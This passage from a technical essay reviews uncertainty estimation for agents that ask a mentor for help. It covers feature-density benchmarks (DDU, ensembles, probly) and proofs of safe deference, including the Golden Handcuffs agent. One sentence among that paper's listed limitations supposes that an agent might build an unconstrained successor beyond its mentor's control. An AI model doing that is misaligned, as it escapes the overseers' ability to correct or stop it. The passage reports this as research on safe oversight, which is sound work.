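We can also measure the harm when the criterion fails. Let ℓ(a, x) be the expected loss of action a for input x. For the inputs that share a given z, the harm from merging them is

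minₐ E[ ℓ(a, x) | z ] − E[ minₐ ℓ(a, x) | z ]

The first term is the loss of the best single action for the whole group. The second is the average loss if the agent could choose the best action for each input separately. The difference is zero if the same action is best for every input in the group.

Suppose the agent must fill a 15 mg prescription. The right number of tablets is one if the label is 15 mg per tablet and ten if it is 1.5 mg. The loss is 0 for the right number, 1 for asking a pharmacist and 100 for a wrong number. If the old and new cameras both photograph a 15 mg label and give the same z, one tablet is best for both photographs, so the harm is zero.

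If the features lose the decimal point, the harm is greater than zero. Let q be the share of 1.5 mg labels among the inputs with this z. Giving one tablet has an average loss of 100q, and asking always has a loss of 1. If q is half a percent, the agent should give one tablet, and the harm is 0.5 per prescription. If q is between 1 and 99 percent, the agent should always ask, and the harm is 1 per prescription. If the features recorded the decimal point, the agent could give the right number of tablets every time without asking.

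The dangerous case is a training set with no 1.5 mg labels. The features are then sufficient for the training distribution, because the definition ignores inputs with probability zero, and the agent can have perfect accuracy on ordinary tests. When it sees a 1.5 mg label in use, it gives one tablet, for a loss of 100, and the density is as high as for a 15 mg label. More training photographs of 15 mg labels would not reveal the problem. The criterion is useful only if the engineer applies it to the inputs the agent will see in use, including kinds missing from the training data.

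By the same criterion, the overlap between cats and dogs is harmless if the network only has to classify pictures as vehicles or non-vehicles, but harmful if it has to identify the animal.

A network that answers correctly because it ignores a change in the input may also be lucky. If it was trained on labels photographed with many cameras, its training data included evidence that brightness doesn't affect the dose. A network trained with one camera may ignore brightness only because nothing in its training required using it. Both networks could give an image from the new camera the same features as before, and so the same high density, even though only the first was trained on evidence that the change is irrelevant.

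Neither the density nor the training accuracy shows which invariances are harmful, so an engineer needs evidence from outside the features. The engineer can collect inputs from the setting where the agent will work, find training examples with nearly the same features, and ask the mentor whether the same action is right for both. The search procedure of Smith and colleagues can supply more extreme pairs. If the mentor gives different answers for a pair, the features have merged, or nearly merged, inputs the agent needs to tell apart. If the mentor gives the same answer for every pair, the engineer has learned only about the kinds of input in the sample, and a kind missing from it could still have familiar features.

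## What the benchmark tests show

Researchers have tested feature density mainly on three tasks: telling one dataset from another, choosing which examples to label, and predicting which of a network's answers are wrong. The first is the most common test and the main source of DDU's early reputation, but it provides the least evidence about what a network knows.

### Detecting another dataset

To run this test, a researcher trains a network on one dataset, scores images from that dataset and from another, and computes the AUROC. The usual rationale, as *probly* puts it, is that an input from a distribution the network was not trained on is the prototypical case of ignorance.

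However, the test does not depend on the network's answers. Suppose an engineer scrambles the final layer of a trained network so that it labels every airplane a frog and every frog a truck. Its accuracy collapses, but the features stay the same, so the density of every image and the AUROC do too. Postels and colleagues call this kind of detection "model-agnostic", because a method can do well at it without considering the predictive model. A high AUROC shows only that the features preserve some difference between the two datasets and that the score responds to it.

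The test can also penalize a correct score. Li and colleagues used a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They checked whether scores based on the model's class probabilities could detect pairs from another collection, SNLI. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the Multi-NLI pairs also accepted more than 95 percent of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers. If the model can answer most of the SNLI pairs correctly, there is little reason for it to be less certain about them.

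Mukhoti and colleagues reported these AUROCs for DDU in 2021:

| Training set | Other dataset | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |

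The ensembles had five networks, or three for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDU matched the ensemble, which scored 0.977 with total entropy instead of mutual information. On ImageNet against ImageNet-O, DDU with a ResNet-50 was the best of the three methods but not far above guessing. The images in ImageNet-O were chosen because an ImageNet classifier labels them confidently although they belong to none of its classes, so softmax entropy was bound to do badly on them.

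Some of DDU's advantage comes from how the network was trained rather than from the density. The softmax column describes networks without spectral normalization. When Mukhoti and colleagues added it, softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 0.774 to 0.854, only about 0.02 below the density score. Without spectral normalization, density still scored 0.875 on SVHN, but it scored 0.781 on Tiny ImageNet, worse than softmax entropy. The benefit of density therefore depends on both the network and the out-of-distribution dataset.

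The *probly* comparison of November 2026 tested more than 20 methods under the same protocol. It separates "near" datasets, whose images resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, such as pictures of textures. Besides the methods described earlier, the table includes evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs Dirichlet parameters directly, and credal relative likelihood, which predicts a set of probability distributions instead of one.

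| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.917 | 0.951 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

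DDU was among the five best methods on CIFAR-10 but among the four worst on the near ImageNet datasets, where it scored almost 0.10 below an ordinary network. SNGP, Posterior Network and evidential deep learning did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns. DUQ did worse in both CIFAR-10 tests, the only ones for which it has results. A successor to Posterior Network scored 0.256 and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it usually ranked the new images as *more* familiar.

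The ImageNet results may be somewhat unfair to these methods. *probly* started from standard pretrained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, whereas DDU, SNGP and Posterior Network depend on how features form during training. Still, an engineer who adds a density score to an existing network faces much the same limitation.

A high AUROC isn't good evidence that the density is accurate. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection of other images improved steadily, even though the fit to the familiar images got worse.

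A one-dimensional example shows how a density that fits the familiar inputs badly can detect new ones better. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and new inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A Gaussian centred far to the left fits them badly but gives 0.92, because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie. If the new inputs had mean −2 instead, the same Gaussian would give 0.08. The best density for detection therefore depends on where the new inputs are, and one tuned on a single benchmark may do worse on others.

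### The unlimited-data argument

Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect other distributions. Their argument considers what happens as the training set grows without limit:

1. With unlimited data from the training distribution, the posterior over the network's parameters settles.
2. The network then has almost no epistemic uncertainty about any input.
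3. Inputs from other distributions still exist.

It follows that low epistemic uncertainty can't show that an input comes from the training distribution.

To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian linear layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over the layer's weights with a Gaussian, averaged the class probabilities over it and used the highest averaged probability as the score. As they added training examples, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result for a single setting of the weights.

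The experiment does not show that the epistemic part of the uncertainty stopped being useful for ranking inputs. In a linear layer with fixed features, more data eventually shrinks the variance of the class scores in the same proportion for every input, so an unfamiliar input with 100 times the variance of a familiar one will keep roughly that ratio. But the averaged probability depends on both the variance and the average class score, and the variance affects it less and less as data is added.

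Suppose there are two classes. The familiar input has average log-odds of 2 and the unfamiliar one has average log-odds of 4, so without any uncertainty the unfamiliar input would get the more confident prediction. Using a standard approximation for the averaged probability:

| Training examples | Variance, familiar | Variance, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
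| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

With 100 examples, the averaged confidence correctly ranks the unfamiliar input as less certain. With 10,000, it ranks that input as more certain, although the ratio of the variances is still 100. This would not affect a detector that ranked inputs by variance. But a detector with a fixed threshold on the variance would accept every input once there were enough examples, so the argument applies to an agent that asks for help only when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed level.

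The argument also assumes that data from one region determine the function everywhere, since otherwise a settled posterior would not imply certainty about every input. This assumption fails under a flexible prior, such as a Gaussian process with the Matérn kernel discussed earlier. D'Angelo and Henning state the general condition that the hypotheses still plausible must agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

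Real networks do not automatically meet this condition. D'Angelo and Henning sampled the weights of finite networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. They found that these networks had the same problem as the infinitely wide ReLU networks described earlier, whose uncertainty need not follow the data. So the reply shows that a network can remain uncertain far from the data even with unlimited training data, but only if an engineer chooses a prior that preserves that uncertainty.

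Li and colleagues' conclusion about detection is correct. It needs only one case in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, such as a learner that knows the outcome is linear. But the conclusion is a criticism of the benchmark more than of epistemic uncertainty. If the learner is right about linearity, it can predict the outcome for inputs from any distribution, so it has no reason to ask a mentor about them. A density score would flag those inputs and do better on the benchmark, even though the flags would be useless.

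D'Angelo and Henning make a related complaint about papers on approximate Bayesian inference. Many such papers report how well a new approximation detects inputs from other datasets, which suggests that the exact posterior would detect them too. If the exact posterior is confident on some of those inputs, an approximation that flags them is a better detector because it matches the posterior less accurately.

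### Aleatoric scores that detect other datasets

Scores for epistemic uncertainty are often no better at detection than scores for aleatoric uncertainty, though they should be if detection measured epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two kinds of score had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Aleatoric scores were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting inputs from other datasets, and epistemic scores were just as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators disagreed.

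In their house-number test, Aldomà and colleagues removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was higher when they ranked images by average remaining entropy, the usual aleatoric score, than when they ranked them by mutual information, an epistemic score. Among images with the same aleatoric score, the average epistemic score was actually lower in mixtures that contained more house numbers.

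One reason the scores move together is mathematical. With two classes and small disagreements, the mutual information of an ensemble is approximately

½ · p(1 − p) · v

where p is the average probability of one class and v is the variance of the log-odds across the networks. Suppose v is the same for every image. An image with p = 0.5 then has about 25 times the mutual information of an image with p = 0.99. The average entropy is also higher for the first image, so the two scores rank all images identically, even though one is supposed to measure ignorance and the other ambiguity.

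The formula used to measure disagreement also affects the results. The *probly* team split the uncertainty of the same CIFAR-10-trained ensembles in several ways. With the entropy-based split, the epistemic score detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.901. The AUROC fell to 0.799 with a split based on the chance of a wrong answer, because that epistemic score is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class.

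Mukhoti and colleagues argue that total entropy succeeds because standard datasets contain few ambiguous images, so a high total usually means that an image is unfamiliar. In their tests, total entropy scored higher than the mutual information of an ensemble on CIFAR-100 against SVHN (0.795 to 0.770), but lower on ImageNet against ImageNet-O (0.512 to 0.555).

For a harder test, they built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy was high for both ambiguous digits and clothing, so its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.84 with each of three networks. Feature density reached 0.999 with DDU's restricted ResNet-18, but only 0.890 and 0.714 with the two older designs.

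Density has the advantage of not using the class probabilities, so it doesn't depend on p(1 − p), and an ambiguous digit can have the same density as a clear one. Density can therefore separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but that doesn't mean it can separate ambiguity from ignorance.

### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a network trains on a few labelled examples, a score selects more from a large unlabelled pool, an expert labels them, and the network trains again. This is closer to a test of knowledge than detection is, because a score does well only if labelling the examples it selects improves the network's predictions. It also resembles DDU's working definition, in which uncertainty about an input falls once that input joins the training set.

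Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added five at a time. The number of labels needed for 90 percent accuracy was:

| Score used to choose | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Mutual information of three networks | 155 |
| DDU density | 160 |
| Total entropy of three networks | 185 |
| Softmax entropy of one network | 245 |

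DDU needed almost as few labels as the best ensemble score and took about a third as much computation to train. The comparison does not include random selection of digits. This omission matters because low-density examples are by definition different from those already labelled, and a varied training set can help even if the score contains no information about what the network has learned.

The difference was larger when the pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50 percent. Softmax entropy is high for ambiguous digits, and a network learns little from many labels for them. The ensemble's mutual information also did well, but its total entropy did not, and neither did SNGP, DUQ or the density of a network without DDU's restrictions. This is the best evidence in Mukhoti's paper that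 density can find useful examples and not just unfamiliar ones, although the researchers designed the pool to penalize scores that react to ambiguity.

*probly* repeated the comparison on other data and included random choice. The figures below are accuracies averaged over all rounds of labelling. Margin sampling chooses the examples whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities.

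| How examples were chosen | Letter recognition | Synthetic classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU's epistemic score | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble's epistemic score | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

On the synthetic data, choosing examples by density was much worse than choosing at random. A plausible reason is that each round took only the 100 lowest-density examples from a pool of about 800,000, and labels for such unusual examples may be of little use for learning about ordinary inputs. DDU did much better, at 0.839, when examples were chosen by its total uncertainty, but this was still below random choice.

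The ensemble's epistemic score also did worse than random choice on the synthetic data, so the problem is not specific to density. The *probly* team found that total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels help locate the boundary. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 is partly due to better predictions, since ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples already matched a single network with margin sampling.

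These results don't refute the claim that low density means ignorance. A network may have learned nothing about a strange input, yet training on that input's label may not improve average accuracy. Unlike an engineer building a training set, an agent deciding whether to ask a mentor needs the right action for the current input, even if no similar input ever comes up again.

### Growing the training set

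Mukhoti and colleagues also compared density with mutual information in their test with growing training sets, mentioned earlier. They trained DDU and five-network ensembles on increasing shares of two datasets and averaged the scores over the test images:

| Training data | Average log density | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | −270 trillion | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | −79 trillion | 0.045 |
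| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.048 |

Density rose and mutual information fell, as expected. The paper reports correlations between negative log density and mutual information of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. But each correlation comes from only three pairs of averages. Three pairs of unrelated Gaussian numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.81 about one time in five, and at least 0.96 about one time in ten.

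More importantly, the test doesn't measure whether density and mutual information identify the same images as uncertain. Any two quantities that improve with more data will be correlated across training sets of different sizes, even if they rank the images within each test set quite differently.

The Dirty-MNIST figures also suggest that the density reflected errors in its own estimation. Increasing the share of data used from 2 to 10 percent raised the log density by about 79 trillion, while the mutual information fell by only about a third. The likely cause is the rank problem described earlier, which makes ordinary test digits appear enormously far away when each class has few examples.

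### Predicting errors under shift

The most relevant tests compare the score with the network's own errors. Postels and colleagues ran such tests on DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods, using data that moved gradually away from the training distribution. They called how well uncertainty tracks the model's performance on such data "calibration". Unlike a detection test, this test would reveal the fault in the network with the scrambled final layer, because that network would give wrong answers for familiar images with high density.

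Postels and colleagues first tested image classifiers on artificially corrupted images. They then tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, using corrupted photographs of city streets and more realistic changes in a driving simulator. The methods scaled to these tasks and detected inputs from other datasets well, but they were poorly calibrated under both artificial and realistic shifts. Postels and colleagues conclude that this undermines the methods' practical use. How well a method detected other datasets therefore did not reliably indicate whether its score would warn of errors.

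A density score could do well on such a test just by measuring how corrupted each image is. Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of lightly corrupted images and 50 percent of heavily corrupted ones. In an equal mixture of the two, a score that measured only the amount of corruption would rank a random error above a random correct answer 74 percent of the time, though it could not predict errors among images with the same corruption. Some errors also come from ambiguity, which density isn't meant to detect. Excess error, meaning error beyond what ambiguity makes unavoidable, would be a fairer target, but measuring it requires the true label probabilities or several labels per image.

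*probly* includes a test on images from the training distribution. The test discards the most uncertain predictions first and averages the accuracy of the rest over all discard rates. For a network that is right 80 percent of the time, random discarding would score 0.80 and perfect discarding 0.98. On ImageNet, DDU scored 0.928 and the ordinary network 0.927. Posterior Network scored 0.879 and SNGP 0.892, although these figures also reflect differences in accuracy. The test ranks predictions by total uncertainty where a method defines it, so DDU's gain of 0.001 may not come from its density.

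The methods that detect other datasets best can still give inaccurate uncertainty estimates. *probly* tested three methods that predict a set of probability distributions, including credal relative likelihood, on microscope images of mouse bone, each labelled by about 15 people. The predicted sets contained the distribution of the human labels for fewer than 5 percent of the images. With so few labels per image, that distribution is noisy and some of these misses may be due to chance, but a strong detection score did not guarantee accurate sets.

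In one medical imaging task, unfamiliarity and error do tend to occur together. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, studied a network that outlines diseased tissue in lung scans. They trained it on 160 scans from several hospitals, and its outlines were worse on scans from other sources. These failures are "silent" because the outlines still look plausible and the network's output probabilities often give no warning. Novice radiologists can also find them hard to spot.

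González and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to features from the middle of the network, computed a Mahalanobis distance for each small block of a scan, and averaged the distances into one score per patient. The score detected scans from other datasets, artificially distorted scans, and scans of the colon and spleen, including cases that other scores missed. Because the method needs no retraining, a hospital could add it to a network already in use.

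Whether a flag is useful still depends on the kind of shift. A lung network cannot produce a useful result for a spleen, so it should always defer there. The study also compared patients with Covid-19 to patients with other kinds of pneumonia. If the network outlines the second group's lesions correctly, flagging those patients would only add to the radiologists' work, however well the score separated the two groups.

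## What proofs about safe deference assume

A good average score on a benchmark is little reassurance if a single mistake can be irreversible. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove that an agent with a mentor will avoid such mistakes while asking for help less and less often. In the main theorems, the agents decide when to ask using signals other than feature density, and the proofs show what those signals have to do.

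The agent needs a mentor because it can't safely discover dangers by itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment with computable probabilities. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues propose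 an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more by doing so.

### A Bayesian agent that plans for the worst case

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter define an agent that reasons with many world-models. A world-model takes the whole history and a proposed action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a prior probability for each world-model and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The value of a plan under a world-model is the average future reward that the world-model predicts for the plan, with later rewards counting for less.

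To choose a plan, the agent lists its world-models from most to least probable and keeps adding them to a set until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then picks the plan whose worst value within that set is highest. Suppose there are three world-models and two plans:

| World-model | Posterior probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
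| 2 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the set contains models 1 and 2, and the agent chooses plan A, whose worst value is 0.8. With β = 0.98, the set contains all three models, which lowers plan A's worst value to 0, so the agent chooses plan B.

The agent also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor's behaviour. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.2. It always defers if its own worst-case value is 0. The signal is therefore how much the agent might gain by deferring. The agent doesn't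 defer in an unfamiliar situation if its plan is about as good as the mentor's under all the plausible world-models.

Now let E be any event that has never happened, such as the agent breaking a vase. The agent's set of world-models includes a doomed version of the true environment, which is identical to it until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The proof that the agent is unlikely to cause E has four steps:

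1. Until E happens, the doomed model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can count against it relative to the truth.
2. The posterior probability of the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the doomed model therefore probably stays in the set that the agent plans against.
4. Under the doomed model, any plan that causes E at the next step has value 0. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, defers.

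If w is the prior probability of the doomed model, then

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 percent risk, β must be 0.99999999. Letting the mentor choose every action at first can help, because this raises the probabilities of both the true model and the doomed one before the agent takes over.

This theorem is attractive because nobody has to define "catastrophe" in advance. A single agent is cautious about every unprecedented event that is simple enough to check for within the computing limits that define its world-models. The agent also doesn't have to imitate the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But once the mentor has caused E, the theorem gives no protection against the agent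 causing it again.

The proofs depend on the true environment being among the agent's world-models. A Bayesian who assumes a straight line when the truth is a curve becomes certain of a wrong answer, and an agent with the wrong world-models could likewise become certain and stop asking the mentor. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption almost harmless by including every computable world-model, but then nobody can compute the posterior. They prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking falls to zero, but they give no number of steps by which either must happen.

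### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from a simpler agent that maximizes ordinary expected value. Its caution comes from its prior, which includes worlds where the reward can drop to −B, for some large B, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little possible gain from trying anything new, but a large possible loss.

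A mentor takes over in two cases. At random times, which become rarer, the agent follows a mentor for a stretch in order to learn from it. The agent also hands over control whenever its own expected value falls to −1 or below. Suppose it gives probability p to receiving −B forever from now on. The best it can expect otherwise is 1, so its value is at most

1 − (B + 1) · p

This is −1 when p = 2/(B + 1). With B = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor, and a larger B makes the agent more cautious.

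Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure of novelty called stopping complexity to say when the agent will think disaster that likely. It is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment. No moment repeats exactly, but only a few can be singled out by a short program, and those count as highly novel. The moment a vase first breaks is one of them, because "stop when a vase first breaks" is a short rule. An ordinary moment in the middle of a routine may have no shorter description than "stop after 48,213,907 steps", and the number alone takes about 26 bits.

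A short rule matters because the prior gives short programs more weight. For every stopping rule, the prior includes worlds that behave as they always have until the rule halts and then give reward −B forever. If the rule is short, these worlds have substantial probability and are consistent with the history, so the agent's expected value falls and the mentor takes over. By the same reasoning, if the agent's next action would create an easily described moment, the action's value is too low for the agent to choose it while in control.

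The safety guarantee follows. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and

B ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a constant C that depends on the programming language, then the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. With a larger B, one precedent is not enough. If B is a thousand times this level, E has to happen at least 36 times before the agent can cause it while acting for itself.

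The other guarantee concerns performance. At all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent can expect nearly as much future reward as if the best of its mentors took over. This improves on the earlier agent, for which Cohen and Hutter proved no rate. But the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already crashed the car, the best mentor can do no better from there, so the performance guarantee still holds, and only the safety guarantee addresses the crash.

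The two guarantees also pull against each other. The expected number of times that a low value brings in a mentor is at most

B / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward and w is now the prior probability of the true environment. With γ = 0.99, w = one in a million and B = 999, that is about 1.4 million handovers over the agent's whole life. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the B that safety requires. If K + C is only 50, B is about 10¹⁵ and the limit is more than 10¹⁸ handovers, so it no longer shows that the agent would become independent in any realistic lifetime. The true number could be far smaller.

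Ebtekar and Cohen list further limitations. The agent isn't computable. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve something that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The mentors must be safe, although they only need to know a safe action, not to recognize every dangerous one.

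### Asking when no similar case supports the action

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use no world-models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. Let m(x) be the mentor's action and s(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes s, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. The chance of survival is the product of the values of s over all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and the aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows.

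The central assumption is local generalization. There is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

| s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Using the mentor's action for x′ at x changes the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the action lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.2 percentage points. The assumption concerns both the world and how the agent represents its inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots wider than 3 mm, a representation that recorded only width would violate local generalization, because spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be close together but need different treatment. A suitable representation would place them far apart.

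Local generalization alone doesn't make deference safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive when the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that the agent knows in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other adds a small risk, which is greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000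 wrong actions. Each adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be chosen with care [by the adversary], because local generalization ties their width to the risk.

Narrower sections allow less risk. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong at every step would still have at least a 61 percent chance of surviving.

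To rule out such cases, the positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent can learn. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The other requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of two actions. The VC condition is easier for a class to satisfy. For example, policies that switch from one action to the other at a cut-off between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. However, the VC version also restricts the distribution of inputs, which at each step may give no region more than 1/σ times its share of the space, for some fixed σ.

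The algorithm combines a learner with a distance check:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random on some steps to get this information.
2. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action a.
3. The agent looks through its stored inputs for the nearest one at which the mentor chose a.
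4. If that input is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes action a.

The check in step 3 depends on the proposed action. Suppose a driving agent proposes to accelerate, but the mentor braked in the nearest stored input, which is almost identical to the current one. Local generalization then implies that braking is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do now, but it implies nothing about accelerating. The agent therefore has to find a nearby case in which the mentor accelerated.

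If such a case exists within distance r, a wrong action costs at most L · r. The learner limits the number of wrong actions, so

total added risk ≤ L · r · (number of wrong actions)

A smaller r makes each mistake less harmful, but the agent then needs more stored inputs to cover the space. In n dimensions, halving r multiplies the number needed by about 2ⁿ, or 4 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵⁴ in 512. In high dimensions, r therefore has to stay large, and the agent has to keep mistakes rare by asking more random questions.

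With the best choice of settings in the proof, the regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* improves the exponent for questions to (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Theorem | Questions, n = 2 | Share of a million steps | Questions, n = 512 | Share of a million steps |
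|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | T^0.9 | 25% | T^(2049/2050) | 99.3% |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | T^(5/6) | 10% | T^(1025/1026) | 98.7% |

With 512 features, the older bound on how often the agent asks would not fall to half of all steps until T reached about 10⁶¹⁷. The logarithm in the regret bound makes that bound rise until T is about 10⁴⁴⁵. These are upper limits for the worst case, so a real agent might ask far less often, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Even in two dimensions, with L, σ and the VC dimension all equal to 1, the newer bound on added risk is about 1.25 after a million steps, which is too large to rule anything out, and about 0.24 after a trillion.

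### Irreversible dynamics

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must collect reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where an action can make some states permanently unreachable. It compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent wrecks the car at the first step, its regret includes all the reward that the mentor goes on to earn. This comparison is stricter than the one in the Golden Handcuffs theorem.

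The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learner that sees the right answer at every step and shows that it still works if it sees answers only on a random sample of steps. The second adds the distance check, which makes the total added risk of catastrophe approach zero. The third shows that any agent with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, so if that bound approaches zero, the average regret per step does too.

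The final stage works because "catastrophe" in the earlier stages can mean any departure from where the mentor's actions would have led. This requires local generalization for the dynamics, which means that if the agent copies an action the mentor took in a state at distance d from its own, the next-state probabilities may differ by at most L · d in total variation, the measure of overlap used earlier.

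The agent needs exact distances in the representation where local generalization holds, though it doesn't need to know L or have the representation itself. This is a strong requirement, which the paper compares to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. If the computed distance can be too small by some fixed amount e, a wrong action can carry an extra risk of L · e however small r becomes, and the proof no longer shows that the total risk approaches zero. The paper suggests that an initial set of labelled examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

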